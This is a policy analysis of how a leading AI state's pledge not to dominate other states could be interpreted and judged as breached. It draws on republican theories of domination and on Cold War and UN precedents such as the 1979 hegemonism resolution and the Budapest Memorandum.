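# What Would Count as Breaking a Pledge Not to Dominate Other States with Advanced AI

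## What the pledge would promise and why a leading state might make it

A non-domination pledge is a state's public promise not to use superior artificial intelligence to control or subjugate other states. No state has made one that is both binding and specific. The idea comes from research on AI systems that would outperform people at most or all mental work, which several AI companies openly aim to build, and on what might follow if one country had them well before the others. In this report, A is the leading state, which has the strongest AI and makes the pledge, and B is a state that A wants to reassure. A breach is conduct, or a state of affairs, that violates the pledge.

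### The fear that the pledge would answer

B's worry starts with the possibility that A's lead could keep growing. If AI systems come to do most of the work of AI research, the country with the better systems will improve them faster. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) traces this reasoning through its proponents' writings and calls it the dominance doctrine. Proponents expect A to turn its lead into military technology, such as missile defences good enough to blunt nuclear retaliation, cyberattacks that disable an enemy's forces before they can respond, and huge coordinated swarms of drones. On this view, the result is a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for a state to secure its preferred outcomes against all others and keep doing so.

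Many analysts doubt that any state could gain such an advantage. If B had nuclear weapons, A would have to reduce the expected harm from retaliation below the level it regards as disastrous, and a handful of surviving warheads might be enough to prevent that. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, a paper from two AI policy research institutes, Patell and Guest (2026) call the necessary capabilities speculative and cite an analysis by Coates that finds such an advantage unlikely on technical grounds. Michael Mazarr of RAND, an American policy research organisation, has a different reason for doubt. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, he expects the power of AI to arrive through many small steps, unevenly across fields, and often with years between a discovery and anything a factory can make. If he is right, no single moment would offer A absolute control.

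The fear can do damage even if the doubters are right, because B acts on what it believes. A preventive war is one that a state starts now because it expects to be weaker later. Patell and Guest argue that a government might even risk nuclear escalation to stop A if it thought A would soon be able to threaten its country's survival.

Nobody knows how likely rivals are to act preventively, and published guesses differ widely. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in 2025 that rivals will sabotage any state's bid for AI dominance, by means ranging from covert damage to training runs to physical attacks on data centres. Mazarr replies that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons, and that neither would know when to strike. He adds that, by most reports, Chinese experts see the competition as gradual and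 do not expect a sudden strategic defeat. His evidence suggests that the preventive motive is more a future possibility than a present one, though he allows that views could change quickly if one clear threshold appeared on the way to superintelligence.

### Restraint, and what a promise is worth

Patell and Guest propose that the United States meet this danger with a strategy they call restraint, which means showing other states that it would not threaten their survival even if it came to own AI that made this easy. They call threatening a state's survival "trampling". That is a high bar, so A could honour restraint and still bully B over tariffs. A pledge against domination, as most people use the word, would rule out more.

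Patell and Guest answer the objection that restraint is a gift to adversaries by arguing that it is in A's own interest. War with a near-equal would be ruinous for A even if A won, and A gives up only the option of crushing a rival. They point to the Cold War, when the United States at times shaped its nuclear forces for stability rather than for the ability to win. But this reasoning applies only to the extent that B can hurt A. A small country with no means of attacking A gives it no such reason for restraint, and small countries are the ones A could most easily dominate. To include them in the pledge, A would need another motive, such as wanting them as customers or partners.

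Patell and Guest imagine a government, A, that vows to use powerful AI only in ways that leave the sovereignty of other countries, such as B, intact. A gives nothing up by saying this, and an A that planned to subjugate B would say it too, since it would gain the most from B's inaction. Scholars of international relations call such statements cheap talk. Breaking a promise normally damages a state's reputation, but Patell and Guest doubt that this would deter A. Voters at home may not mind a broken promise to a foreign rival, and a state with a decisive strategic advantage may no longer need anyone's good opinion. Officials also change, and those who stay may want different things once overwhelming power is within reach. Patell and Guest therefore treat a public promise as one layer among others that demand more of A, such as placing its chips in a country that could seize them.

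They are more hopeful if B is unsure how much of a threat A poses. B may doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that A is on course to get one, or that A would use it to dominate B. Each doubt lowers the risk B sees, so A has to do less to reassure B.

Suppose B would lose an amount *c* by going to war now and a larger amount *V* by being subjugated later, as in the model in Patell and Guest's appendix. B prefers to wait as long as *pV* < *c*, where *p* is the probability it gives to subjugation. With invented values of 30 for *c* and 100 for *V*, B attacks once *p* passes 30%. Suppose B thinks it 50% likely that a decisive advantage is possible, 80% likely that A gets one if so, and 90% likely that A then uses it against B. Multiplying these gives a *p* of 36%, so B attacks. If the pledge, with whatever A does to back it up, lowers the last figure to 70%, *p* falls to 28% and B waits.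 If B were instead certain that a decisive advantage was possible and that A would get one, the same pledge would lower *p* from 90% to 70%, and B would still prefer war.

The pledge is also more reassuring if B expects to catch up eventually, because A then only has to keep it until that happens. But this kind of reassurance is fragile. If peace depends on a few percentage points of B's confidence in A, a dispute over whether A has already broken the pledge could be enough to make B prefer conflict again, even if A had done nothing wrong. That is a reason to word the pledge carefully before anyone makes it.

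In Mazarr's own plan, the formal promise is about preemption. The United States and China would each commit not to attack or sabotage the other's AI progress. As a second step, the United States would show restraint in how it uses new AI capabilities, so that others do not conclude it means to subjugate them. Mazarr does not propose making this restraint a formal pledge. The two steps look like a bargain in which the rival promises not to strike and the leading state promises not to dominate, though he does not present them as an exchange. He also concedes that the two countries trust each other too little for promises alone to solve the problem, and he adds intelligence gathering, continued investment in AI and a large effort to make society harder to damage.

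Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, suggested a pledge with different timing in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. In the passage that Amadori and colleagues quote, the United States waits until it is clearly going to win, then offers China and other adversaries a deal. It would promise them a share of the peaceful benefits and "guaranteeing noninterference in their affairs" in exchange for a regime of non-proliferation and safety norms. One of his reasons is again the preventive motive, since he wants to avoid a last-ditch military attempt at sabotage. The weakness is that B would accept the promise when it had the least power to enforce it, and non-proliferation would also require B to give up its best chance of catching up. B might well doubt that A would still keep the promise ten years later.

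### What governments have said so far

The official texts closest to such a pledge are Chinese. In the *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs declared that states should respect one another's sovereignty and obey local law when they supply AI products and services abroad. It opposed using AI to manipulate public opinion, spread disinformation, intervene in other countries' internal affairs or jeopardise their sovereignty. It also opposed using "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures" to create barriers or disrupt the global AI supply chain.

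The ministry's list outlines much of what a non-domination pledge would need, but the ministry introduced it as suggestions, and almost all the verbs are "we should" and "we oppose". China put its position on record, so another government could fairly call it a hypocrite for running an AI disinformation campaign. But it did not define intervention or monopoly, name anyone who would judge a complaint, or accept any consequence for a violation. The clause on monopolies opposes barriers and disruption that work through a monopoly, so a state that held one and kept selling to everybody would not obviously violate it. ChinaTalk, in *Beijing's Vision of Global AI Governance*, read the phrases about monopolies and coercive measures as criticism of the West, and they make good sense as a description of other states' conduct.

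The second text is a speech Xi Jinping gave on 17 July 2026. ABC News, in *China's Xi calls for step up of global effort in AI* (2026), carried an Associated Press report that paraphrased the Chinese president as saying no single nation should dominate AI. In the official English version, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (2026), Xi said that AI development "should not be a solo performance by a single country, but a symphony". These are different claims, because a country could develop AI alone without dominating its neighbours, or develop it with partners and still dominate them. Xi was talking about who takes part in building and governing AI, and he made no promise about what China would do with a lead.

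The commitments Xi did make for China were specific enough for anyone to check in 2031. China would provide 5,000 places in AI training and seminar programmes for developing countries within five years, and give 30 countries access to an AI weather-warning system.

The speech was aimed mostly at the developing world, which points to the other motive for a pledge, winning over states that could never threaten the leader. In *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, a forum on the speech held by Stanford's DigiChina project, Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China saw the popularity of Chinese open-source models as a chance to make other countries dependent on Chinese technology. Johanna Costigan, DigiChina's editor-at-large, doubted that Beijing would put its promises of diversity and equality above its political preferences. For example, she found it hard to imagine Beijing supporting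 Taiwan's effort to reduce its reliance on Chinese language models by building its own.

The United States has made general pledges to respect sovereignty, in the UN Charter and the Shanghai Communiqué with China, as Patell and Guest note, but those long predate AI of this kind. As officials described it up to early December 2026, the agenda of its recent talks with China covered accidents, misunderstandings and human command, but not how the stronger side should treat the weaker. In September the two governments agreed to hold what the White House calls a Super Intelligence Dialogue, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the two sides would share testing methods and set up a direct channel for alerts about serious AI incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and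 China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump opposed global regulation of AI and Xi asked for cooperation on safety, according to the headline of Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Bessent said the next day that the two had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, as AsiaOne reported in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

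### The form of a promise

If A did want to make the pledge, it would have to choose a form, and the choices affect what B can later say.

A political pledge is one that a state does not intend to be legally binding. If A breaks it, B can protest, withdraw favours and stop believing A. A legal pledge, usually a treaty, adds an obligation under international law, so a breach makes A legally responsible and may give B a right to a remedy. A pledge's form does not always determine whether it is political or legal. In 1974 the International Court of Justice held that France's public statements that it would stop atmospheric nuclear tests were legally binding because France had intended to be bound.

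The wording can be vague or precise whatever form the pledge takes, and even a press statement can be exact, as Xi's 5,000 training places show. A vague standard, such as "no position of dominance", requires judgement in each case, while a precise rule, such as "no disabling of chips already sold", names the forbidden act in advance. Choosing between them is unusually awkward for a pledge about AI. A standard can cover methods of control that nobody has thought of yet, but A will interpret it in its own favour and B will interpret it suspiciously. A rule leaves less to argue about, but A can obey it and still get the same result another way.

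B would also need a way to tell whether A was keeping the pledge. Monitoring means watching for breaches by any means, including spying and public data, and B can do it without A's consent. Mazarr's plan relies heavily on it. Verification means agreed procedures by which a state lets others check that it complies, so it needs A's cooperation. It would also be hard. Patell and Guest point out that to confirm that A could not or would not dominate other states, B would have to learn what A's known AI systems are able and inclined to do, and also establish that A has no powerful hidden systems.

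Neither kind of checking is much use until B knows what to look for. Suppose A has announced, in a sentence or two and in good faith, that it will not use its lead in AI to dominate other states. What would A have to do to break that promise?

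## Domination as a position and domination as conduct

On one influential theory, A could dominate other states without doing anything to them. In *Domination and Subordination* (2026), Philip Pettit of Princeton University restates his view, which he has defended since the 1990s, that one party dominates another by having a certain kind of power over it, even if it never uses that power. On this reading of the pledge, the position reading, A could break its promise just by getting far enough ahead. On the conduct reading, A breaks the pledge only by doing or threatening certain things.

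### The kindly master

Pettit models domination on Roman slavery. A slave with a kind master might do as he pleased all his life, but the Romans still called him unfree, because he could do so only while his master let him. Philosophers who have revived this idea call themselves republicans, after the Roman republic.

Under Pettit's current definition, one person dominates another in a choice if they have the power to interfere in it more or less at will. Interfering means removing an option, replacing it with a different one (usually by attaching a penalty), misrepresenting it, or credibly threatening to do any of these. One of his examples is an employer who could fire workers for their political opinions but lets them speak freely at election time, so that they speak freely only with the employer's permission.

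The remedy is to put the power under outside control. Lovett and Pettit (2019), in *Preserving Republican Freedom*, require protection that would still hold if the powerful party changed its mind. A law that a master cannot evade would meet this requirement, but his good nature would not. Republican theorists disagree about who or what must exercise the control. Some say it must be the weaker party, directly or indirectly, while others would accept people who side with it or a well-designed constitution.

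This is awkward for a pledge, because a kind master could promise self-restraint too. Lovett and Pettit accept that virtuous self-restraint does not remove domination. On their theory, A cannot stop dominating B by promising to stop. A would have to give someone else some control over its power.

Pettit suggests that people have enough protection, even without perfect security, when they can look each other in the eye without good reason for fear or deference. He thinks social norms or the prospect of ostracism can sometimes provide that protection as well as law does. He considers domination a serious complaint only when it reaches a person's basic liberties, which are the choices that matter most for living well in a given society and that everyone can make at the same time.

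Pettit extended the theory to countries in "A Republican Law of Peoples" (2010), where he argued that representative states should be free from domination by one another and by multinational and international bodies. Cécile Laborde and Miriam Ronzoni, in "What Is a Free State?" (2016), also counted the ways globalisation structurally undermines states' freedom as domination. Meine (2022), in *Free states for free citizens!?*, groups these writers as republican internationalists, who want international institutions to prevent domination among states and want states to keep control of those institutions.

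The idea of basic liberties carries over to countries quite well. Every state can set its own taxes and choose its own government without preventing others from doing the same, but they cannot all have the strongest army or the best AI. So A would take a basic liberty from B by gaining the power to overrule B's choice of taxes or government, but not merely by being ahead.

Pettit's limit to representative states is harder to apply to a pledge. *The Domination of States* (2016) rejects the limit because anyone who dominates a state, representative or not, also dominates its people in their most basic political power. If the United States were A, the limit would probably exclude China, the rival that A would most need to reassure. A pledge meant to prevent war would have to cover every state, regardless of which states philosophers think deserve protection.

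### Does A break the pledge by leading?

With Pettit's theory behind it, a literal reading of the pledge leads to this argument:

1. A's lead in AI gives it uncontrolled power to interfere in B's important choices.
2. To hold such power over B is to dominate B, even if A never uses it.
3. A has promised not to dominate B.
4. So A breaks its promise by leading, whatever it does.

Whether the lead gives A such power is a question of fact, and the answer may differ for different choices B makes. A better model does not by itself let A rewrite B's tax law. But if B's banks and hospitals ran on A's models, A could threaten to switch the models off, even while B's nuclear weapons kept A's army out.

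Pettit adds that an agent unaware of its means of interfering does not, strictly, have the power to interfere. If A had never tested what its newest system could do to B's power grid, it would not yet dominate B in that respect, but it might begin to by running the test. A pledge that depended on this condition would discourage A from finding out what its own systems can do.

The phrase "whatever it does" is also too strong. Pettit objects to uncontrolled power, and A could lead while letting others control how it uses its lead, for example by giving them a way to shut down its AI chips. So the argument shows at most that A breaks the pledge if it leads without such control.

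Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, who defend a more traditional liberal view of freedom, dispute the claim that having power over others is domination even if it is never used. They think freedom depends on how probable interference is. Kramer imagines a gentle giant who could easily rule the people around him but wants only to be left alone, and sees little threat to their freedom as long as the giant is very unlikely to change. In *The Impossibility of "Freedom as Independence"*, Carter and Shnayderman (2018) raise a related objection to a view close to Pettit's. They argue that if the mere possibility of a constraint makes people unfree, then unfreedom is everywhere. International politics gives these critics plenty of support. For decades, the United States and Russia have been able to destroy almost any other country, so if the pledge strictly forbids being in a position to dominate, either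 would break it on the day it signed, with or without AI.

Lovett and Pettit reply that republicans do care about probability. They ask how likely the weaker party's protections would be to hold if the powerful party turned hostile, however unlikely that is. Suppose B thinks A has a 5% chance of turning hostile and, if it does, a 90% chance of getting its way. Carter and Kramer focus on the overall risk, which is 4.5%, while Lovett and Pettit focus on the 90%. If A elects a gentler government and the 5% drops to 1%, the overall risk falls to 0.9%, but on the republican view A dominates B as much as before. If A instead gives B some means of stopping it, and the 90% drops to 10%, B is freer on both views.

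If B is deciding whether to start a preventive war, it needs the overall risk, as in Patell and Guest's model. But the 5% is a guess about people who may leave office next year. The 90% depends on weapons and institutions, which usually change more slowly, so it may be a better guide to B's position in ten years. Laborde (2024), in *Being Free, Feeling Free*, narrows the gap between the two camps by describing republican unfreedom as exposure to a risk of arbitrary interference. She argues that in some circumstances this unfreedom depends on which beliefs about probability are warranted. On a view like hers, a tiny chance of interference need not make B unfree.

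Simpson (2017), in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom*, argues that nobody could escape domination as Pettit defines it. He imagines a slave with three benevolent masters, any two of whom could overpower him together, though none could do it alone. The slave can do as he likes only because they jointly allow it, so by Pettit's standard they dominate him. But everyone who lives among other people is in this situation, since some group could always overpower them. Simpson also describes an Indian village where upper-caste people once attacked Dalits, who are at the bottom of the caste system, for using the communal well. If every villager sincerely gave up caste, only their convictions would change, so Pettit would have to say that a Dalit at the well was no freer than before, which is hard to believe.

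Lovett and Pettit answer that a group does not have the power to interfere just because its members would be strong enough together. Its members must also be in a position to know that the others are willing, and to have a plan for acting. Two strangers who would each like to attack a passing jogger cannot do it together if neither knows about the other. An alliance with a joint command and war plans would meet these conditions, but a random dozen of B's neighbours would not.

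The reply preserves the idea that a state could be free of domination, but it doesn't help A, which is one state with one government and so needs no partners to act against B. Simpson's own conclusion is more helpful to A. He holds that freedom always depends partly on other people's virtue, and if he is right, A's self-restraint is worth something to B even though nobody enforces it.

In *Individualism, Systematic Domination, and Democratic Representation* (2025), Niko Kolodny, a philosopher at Berkeley, calls concerns about domination an "unstable amalgam" of two other concerns. People want security against encroachment on what is theirs, and they do not want anyone above them in a social hierarchy. Kolodny thinks that only individual human beings can be one another's superiors or inferiors. If so, one country cannot be another's inferior, and B's only remaining complaint is the danger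 that A will actually encroach on it, which would favour the conduct reading.

Pettit is willing to assume that dominating a group matters only because of how it affects the group's members. But he could still say that B's citizens have a complaint even if A never acts. If A could overrule their parliament at will, they would govern themselves only with A's permission, and they might start to defer to A. During the Cold War, Finnish politicians and newspapers avoided criticising the Soviet Union, often without any specific demand from Moscow. A conduct reading that looked only for threats would miss much of this self-censorship, which is the best reason to take the position reading seriously.

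### Position, conduct or survival

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, distinguish two kinds of assurance that a country ahead in AI could give. A balance of power guarantee would keep any state in a group of major states from getting too far ahead of the others in AI. A sovereignty guarantee would let the balance shift but assure the others that the leader's AI would not threaten their sovereignty, above all by undermining their nuclear deterrents.

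To preserve the balance, Aarne and Petrie suggest measures such as limits on the computing power used to train a model, shared access to the best models, a veto for each bloc over the others' AI computing, or a single international project. They think limits on computing power would slow a runaway lead but not fully prevent it, because better algorithms get more out of the same machines. These measures are close to what the position reading requires, but not identical. A veto could give B control over A's power while leaving A well ahead. And if A and B were equally strong, both might dominate a small neighbour outside the deal.

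Under a sovereignty guarantee, A might promise not to develop advanced missile defences, or not to deploy powerful non-nuclear weapons that could threaten others. Such a promise falls somewhere between the position and conduct readings, because A could break it by building a weapon it never fires.

Aarne and Petrie expect leading states to prefer sovereignty guarantees, which would let them keep most of the benefits of AI, and lagging states to push for a balance of power while they still have some leverage. Lagging states have good reason to do this, because a list of forbidden technologies can only include those that people foresee. By the time a leading state invents something not on the list, a lagging state may be too weak to bargain.

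A promise based on Patell and Guest's idea of trampling, or threatening a state's survival, would be much narrower than a pledge not to dominate. If A promised only not to trample B, it could still dictate B's foreign policy, choose B's trading partners and read B's ministers' email, as long as B continued to exist as a state.

The narrow promise is still useful because it addresses the fear most likely to start a war, and A could make it without giving up any of its ordinary diplomacy.

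A promise about conduct could go much further, ruling out acts against B that fall well short of destroying it while letting A keep its lead. But B would have no grounds to complain about its own quiet deference to A, or about A's growing ability to hurt it, until A acted, and by then it might be too late for B to respond.

### An economy bigger than all the others

*Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), a tentative Forethought essay by Tom Davidson, describes how the country that leads in AI might come to produce nearly all the world's output, and so gain a decisive strategic advantage, without acting aggressively or breaking any international norm.

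If two economies grow at the same steady rate, their relative size never changes. According to the essay, this would stop being true once AI and robots could do most work. Output could then buy more labour, which would produce more output, and growth would keep speeding up. In the essay's simplest model, an economy's growth rate is proportional to its size. If economy A starts with 60% of world output and everyone else forms a single trading bloc with 40%, then by the time A has doubled in size, the others have grown by half and A's share is 67%. A's share is 86% when it reaches ten times its original size, and 98% when it reaches a hundred times.

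For this to work, A has to start with more than half of world output, since otherwise the other countries could trade with one another and outgrow it. The United States has about a quarter. Forethought points out that Britain's share grew eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and estimates that a similar rise would take the United States to about 70%. Forethought acknowledges that in 2025 most economists did not expect AI to speed up growth significantly.

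The essay gives the most weight to the objection that other countries can copy what A invents, and that copying is easier than inventing. A's own companies would also spread the technology by selling it, because the factories, workers and raw materials that AI needs are mostly abroad. The essay tentatively concludes that A could outgrow the world only through a large, coordinated effort to stop the technology from spreading, which would mean blocking sales that would have made A richer. So A would not need to threaten anyone, but growth alone probably would not be enough.

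A country could also make a temporary lead permanent by taking resources that nobody owns yet. For example, less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, and a country that captured most of the rest while it was ahead could stay ahead even after others caught up in technology.

The table gives the verdicts on three versions of the case, with an open threat added for comparison.

| What A does | Position reading | Conduct reading | Promise not to trample |
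|---|---|---|---|
| Outgrows everyone while selling freely to all | Breach once A has unchecked power over B | No breach | No breach |
| Bars its companies from selling key technology abroad, so that others stay behind | Breach once A has unchecked power over B | Breach only if the pledge forbids it | No breach |
| Claims most of the solar system's energy while it is ahead | Breach once A has unchecked power over B, and perhaps for good | Breach only if the pledge forbids it | No breach |
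| Tells B to drop an ally or lose A's supplies | Already in breach if its power is unchecked | Breach | Breach only if losing the supplies would threaten B's survival |

If domination is read as a position, it is hard to say when the breach occurs. A's share of output passes 67%, then 86%, and no particular day marks the breach. A large share also does not amount to power over B. A self-sufficient B with nuclear weapons might become unimportant to a much larger A without having to obey it. B may be in more danger of domination if A sells it everything than if A refuses to trade, because B will come to depend on what it buys. Losing access to A's technology would leave B poorer but might also leave it with fewer reasons to defer to A.

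Under the conduct reading, A does not break its pledge by growing and trading freely, and I think that is right for a promise about what A will do. It is less satisfying if A ends up with 98% of world output and B has only A's promise to protect it. A could partly fix this by also promising not to take some of the steps towards such a position, such as barring sales to B to keep it behind. B could then object while it still had some leverage, though the two would probably argue about why A had barred the sales.

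The conduct reading is much more useful for judging a particular tariff or cyberattack. On the position reading, a state A with unchecked power over state B is in breach both before it imposes a tariff and after it lifts it, so the reading can't tell B whether the tariff itself was a violation. A leading state is also more likely to accept limits on its actions than a pledge it might break just by succeeding. The conduct reading also fits the title of the UN General Assembly's 1979 resolution against hegemonism (34/103), which refers to a "policy".

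A's position still affects how much pressure its actions put on B. If A is one of ten chip suppliers and threatens to stop selling to B, B can buy from the other nine, but if A is the only supplier, the same threat may leave B with no real choice. Whether B has a real choice also matters when lawyers ask if pressure amounts to coercion. B would therefore have good reason to track A's growing power even if the pledge covered only A's conduct.

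## How earlier pledges in vague terms were disputed

Governments have made promises like this before, in words at least as vague. The nearest precedent is resolution 34/103 against hegemonism, in which the UN General Assembly (1979) declared that no state shall "seek a position of dominance, either globally or in any region of the world". With "through AI" added, the declaration could serve as a non-domination pledge. It is weaker than a pledge in one way, because Assembly resolutions of this kind do not bind states, and no state signed it. But 111 governments voted for it, after a debate in which many of them explained how they interpreted it.

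### Whom the 1979 resolution was about

Hegemony has long meant one state's leadership over a group of others, but by the 1970s Chinese diplomats were using "hegemonism" mainly for Soviet power. In the Shanghai Communiqué of 1972, the United States and China said that neither should seek hegemony in the Asia-Pacific region and that both opposed any other country's efforts to establish it, plainly meaning the Soviet Union. China wanted the same clause in its peace treaty with Japan. The talks lasted from 1974 to 1978, partly because the Soviet Union objected so strongly. Japan accepted the clause along with an article saying that the treaty did not affect either side's relations with third countries. This let Japan oppose hegemony while telling the Soviet Union that the clause was not aimed at any particular country.

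In September 1979 the Soviet Union asked the UN General Assembly to condemn hegemonism. Introducing the proposal, Soviet ambassador Oleg Troyanovsky said the political essence of hegemonism, the attempt to dominate other countries, was "perfectly clear", according to the Assembly's *Verbatim Record of the 5th Meeting* (1979). Jordan's delegate, who spoke next, thought defining the term was almost academic, but he described hegemony as the effort to exercise undue and illegitimate influence, openly or covertly, over how other states make decisions.

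China responded with its own draft. The committee's report, *Inadmissibility of the Policy of Hegemonism in International Relations* (UN General Assembly, 1979), contains both texts. The Soviet draft defined hegemonism as "the desire of some States to dominate other States and peoples" and condemned it in every form. China's draft was closer to a list of acts. In it, China demanded that the states concerned withdraw their invading forces, stop waging wars by proxy, and stop imposing "limited sovereignty", a phrase for Moscow's claim that it could intervene in other socialist countries. China had invaded Viet Nam that February but had since pulled out, so the demand for withdrawal required little of it.

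China's delegate, Lai Yali, complained that the Soviet draft named neither the culprits nor what they had done. According to the UN General Assembly's *Verbatim Record of the 49th Meeting* (1979), he said this was deliberate and compared the Soviet Union to a thief crying "catch the thief". He recalled that for most of the decade any mention of hegemonism, even in other countries' bilateral documents, had infuriated Soviet leaders. He said that if the Soviet Union was now sincere, it could leave the territories it occupied and close its foreign bases.

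Neither draft came to a vote. A group of mostly non-aligned countries, including India, Yugoslavia and Cuba, wrote a compromise that described hegemonism as a policy "to control, dominate and subjugate" others politically, economically, ideologically or militarily. These terms are no easier to apply than "hegemonism" itself. The speeches show why both rivals could accept the text. The accusations in the table come from the meeting where Lai spoke and from another later that day, recorded in the UN General Assembly's *Verbatim Record of the 50th Meeting* (1979).

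| Delegation | Whom it accused of hegemonism | Its vote in committee |
|---|---|---|
| China | The Soviet Union, and Viet Nam as its regional agent | For |
| Viet Nam | China | For |
| Democratic Kampuchea, the Khmer Rouge government that Viet Nam had overthrown but that kept Cambodia's UN seat | Viet Nam and its Soviet backers, without naming either | For |
| Zambia | The white-minority governments of Rhodesia and South Africa, and rich countries that use economic blackmail | For |
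| Iraq | Israel | For |
| Albania | The United States, the Soviet Union and China | None recorded |

The Soviet Union, which also voted for the text, left it to its allies to make accusations. Mongolia, a close ally, told the UN General Assembly that the country on its southern border (China) was continually encroaching on its sovereignty. China voted for the text in committee, and minutes later Viet Nam's delegate said that the text condemned exactly what China had done to his country.

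Zambia's delegate said that some countries withdrew services from developing countries to paralyse their economies. B might fear something similar from a state that runs its cloud computing. The Ivory Coast's delegate came close to the position reading, pointing out that the UN Charter itself makes five states pre-eminent by giving them a veto in the Security Council.

Only Australia, Canada, Israel and the United States voted against the text. Their votes are weak evidence that they objected to vagueness, because the text also condemned Zionism as a form of racism, and the American delegate said that his country would have abstained if the sponsors had removed that passage. But he also dismissed "vague abstractions like hegemonism" and saw no use in trying to define them. The nine members of the European Community abstained, saying that "hegemonism" had no internationally accepted definition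 and would cause friction, and that the committee was trying "to prohibit what is already prohibited".

The full Assembly adopted the resolution on 14 December, with 111 votes for, 4 against and 26 abstentions, according to the United Nations. About ten days later, Soviet troops began entering Afghanistan. Moscow said the Afghan government had asked for help, but Soviet forces killed that government's leader within days of arriving. In January the Assembly held an emergency session, which one delegate suggested calling the "emergency special session against hegemonism", according to the UN General Assembly's *7th Plenary Meeting* (1980). The Assembly deplored the armed intervention and called for foreign troops to leave, according to the Assembly for Peace Handbook's *6th Emergency Special Session* (2024), but the last Soviet troops did not leave until nine years later.

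The invasion supports what the Europeans had said. The Charter already prohibited invasion, so the Assembly could condemn the Soviet Union's conduct without defining dominance. The new wording would have been more useful for less obvious kinds of control, such as the withdrawal of services that Zambia described, but the delegates had each blamed other states for those and agreed on nothing else about them.

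### "Unilateral advantage"

The United States and the Soviet Union also made a pledge in vague terms, although they were only two governments negotiating in private rather than 150 debating in public. At a summit in Moscow in May 1972, Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed twelve Basic Principles of Relations. They agreed that "efforts to obtain unilateral advantage at the expense of the other" were inconsistent with the peaceful relations they wanted, but they did not explain how to tell a unilateral advantage from an ordinary diplomatic success.

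In *Managing U.S.-Soviet Rivalry* (1983), the political scientist Alexander George examined the quarrels that followed and argued that the two sides had never really agreed. The Soviet leaders valued the document mainly because it treated them as America's equals. It also included the phrase "peaceful coexistence", which in Soviet doctrine was compatible with helping revolutionary movements abroad. Nixon and his adviser Henry Kissinger hoped the principles would restrain such help.

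The first big dispute came in October 1973, when Egypt and Syria attacked Israel. The Soviet Union had learned of the attack a few days earlier and flown its advisers' families out, but it had not plainly warned Washington. American critics called this a breach. Moscow could answer that Brezhnev had told Nixon in June that war was likely, and that a fuller warning would have betrayed its allies. Moscow soon had its own complaint. Kissinger's diplomacy after the war gave the United States a fairly unilateral advantage by drawing Egypt towards it and leaving the Soviet Union mostly out.

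A worse dispute arose over Angola in 1975, when the Soviet Union armed one side in the civil war and Cuba sent thousands of troops to fight for it. Kissinger accused Moscow of breaking the rules of détente, the relaxation of tension that the principles were meant to support, though the United States had secretly been arming the other side. Brezhnev told his party's congress in February 1976 that détente did not abolish the laws of class struggle, in effect denying that he had ever promised what the Americans thought he had.

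George thought the appearance of agreement was itself harmful. Americans who believed that the Soviet Union had promised restraint felt cheated when it showed none, and détente lost support at home. By the spring of 1976, President Ford had stopped using the word. Clearer wording probably would not have saved the policy, since the two governments wanted incompatible things in the Third World. They might have failed to sign anything clearer, but they would have known what they had and had not agreed to.

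A and B could make the same mistake sincerely. A might sign a non-domination pledge believing that it limits only conduct, and feel free to build the strongest AI it could as long as it threatened nobody. B might sign believing that the pledge also limits A's position, and expect A to share control of its systems or slow down. Both would be satisfied with the wording until A announced a much better model.

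### Belarus and the purpose of a sanction

The Budapest Memorandum of 1994 is a harder test for critics of vague pledges because its wording is narrower. Belarus had agreed to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and give up the Soviet warheads on its soil. In return, the United States, Britain and Russia promised not to use economic coercion "designed to subordinate to their own interest" Belarus's use of its sovereign rights "and thus to secure advantages of any kind". They took the phrase from the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, in which 35 states set out principles for their relations in Europe.

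In November 2007 the United States imposed sanctions on Belneftekhim, a state-owned petrochemicals group. Belarus's ambassador in Washington said this broke the Memorandum. David Kramer, a senior State Department official, replied that the sanctions were "wholly consistent with our political commitments and our obligations", as the Belarusian opposition news site Charter 97 reported in *David Kramer*. Kramer also said the ambassador was trying to distract people from Western criticism of his government.

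The dispute grew the following March, when Belarus thought Washington was tightening the sanctions. In the *Statement of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of the Republic of Belarus*, the government called the measures a "gross violation" of the Memorandum and recalled its ambassador. It also made the American ambassador leave and limited the number of US diplomats in Minsk to five, according to the Congressional Research Service (2013).

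Much of the disagreement was about the Memorandum's clause on purpose, under which a sanction is a breach only if the United States designed it to make Belarus serve American interests and to gain something. Belarusian officials tended to leave this clause out when they paraphrased the Memorandum. In the March statement, the ministry wrote that the United States had promised "not to exert any economic pressure". Five years later, a ministry spokesman said that the United States had promised not to use economic coercion "in any circumstances", as reported in Charter 97's *MFA attacks the USA because of sanctions*. Without the clause, any sanction would be a breach.

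The US embassy, however, attributed a later round of sanctions to the crackdown on the opposition and the jailing of political prisoners, and called for the prisoners' release, in a statement carried by the news site UDF.by. It added that Belarus itself had acknowledged the importance of democracy and human rights at an international summit in Astana. On this argument, the sanctions were meant to benefit Belarusians, and the United States gained nothing from them. Belarus could reply that deciding whom to prosecute is a sovereign right, and that "advantages of any kind" is broad enough to cover a friendlier government in Minsk. Both readings are defensible. Choosing between them would require knowing why Washington acted, and governments usually have several reasons at once.

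Stanislau Shushkevich, the first leader of independent Belarus, sided with the United States. According to Charter 97's *Stanislau Shushkevich*, he said that Washington had never promised not to impose sanctions on the Belarusian authorities. His point suggests that the pledging state could also get around the promise by saying it was made to a country, not to whoever rules it.

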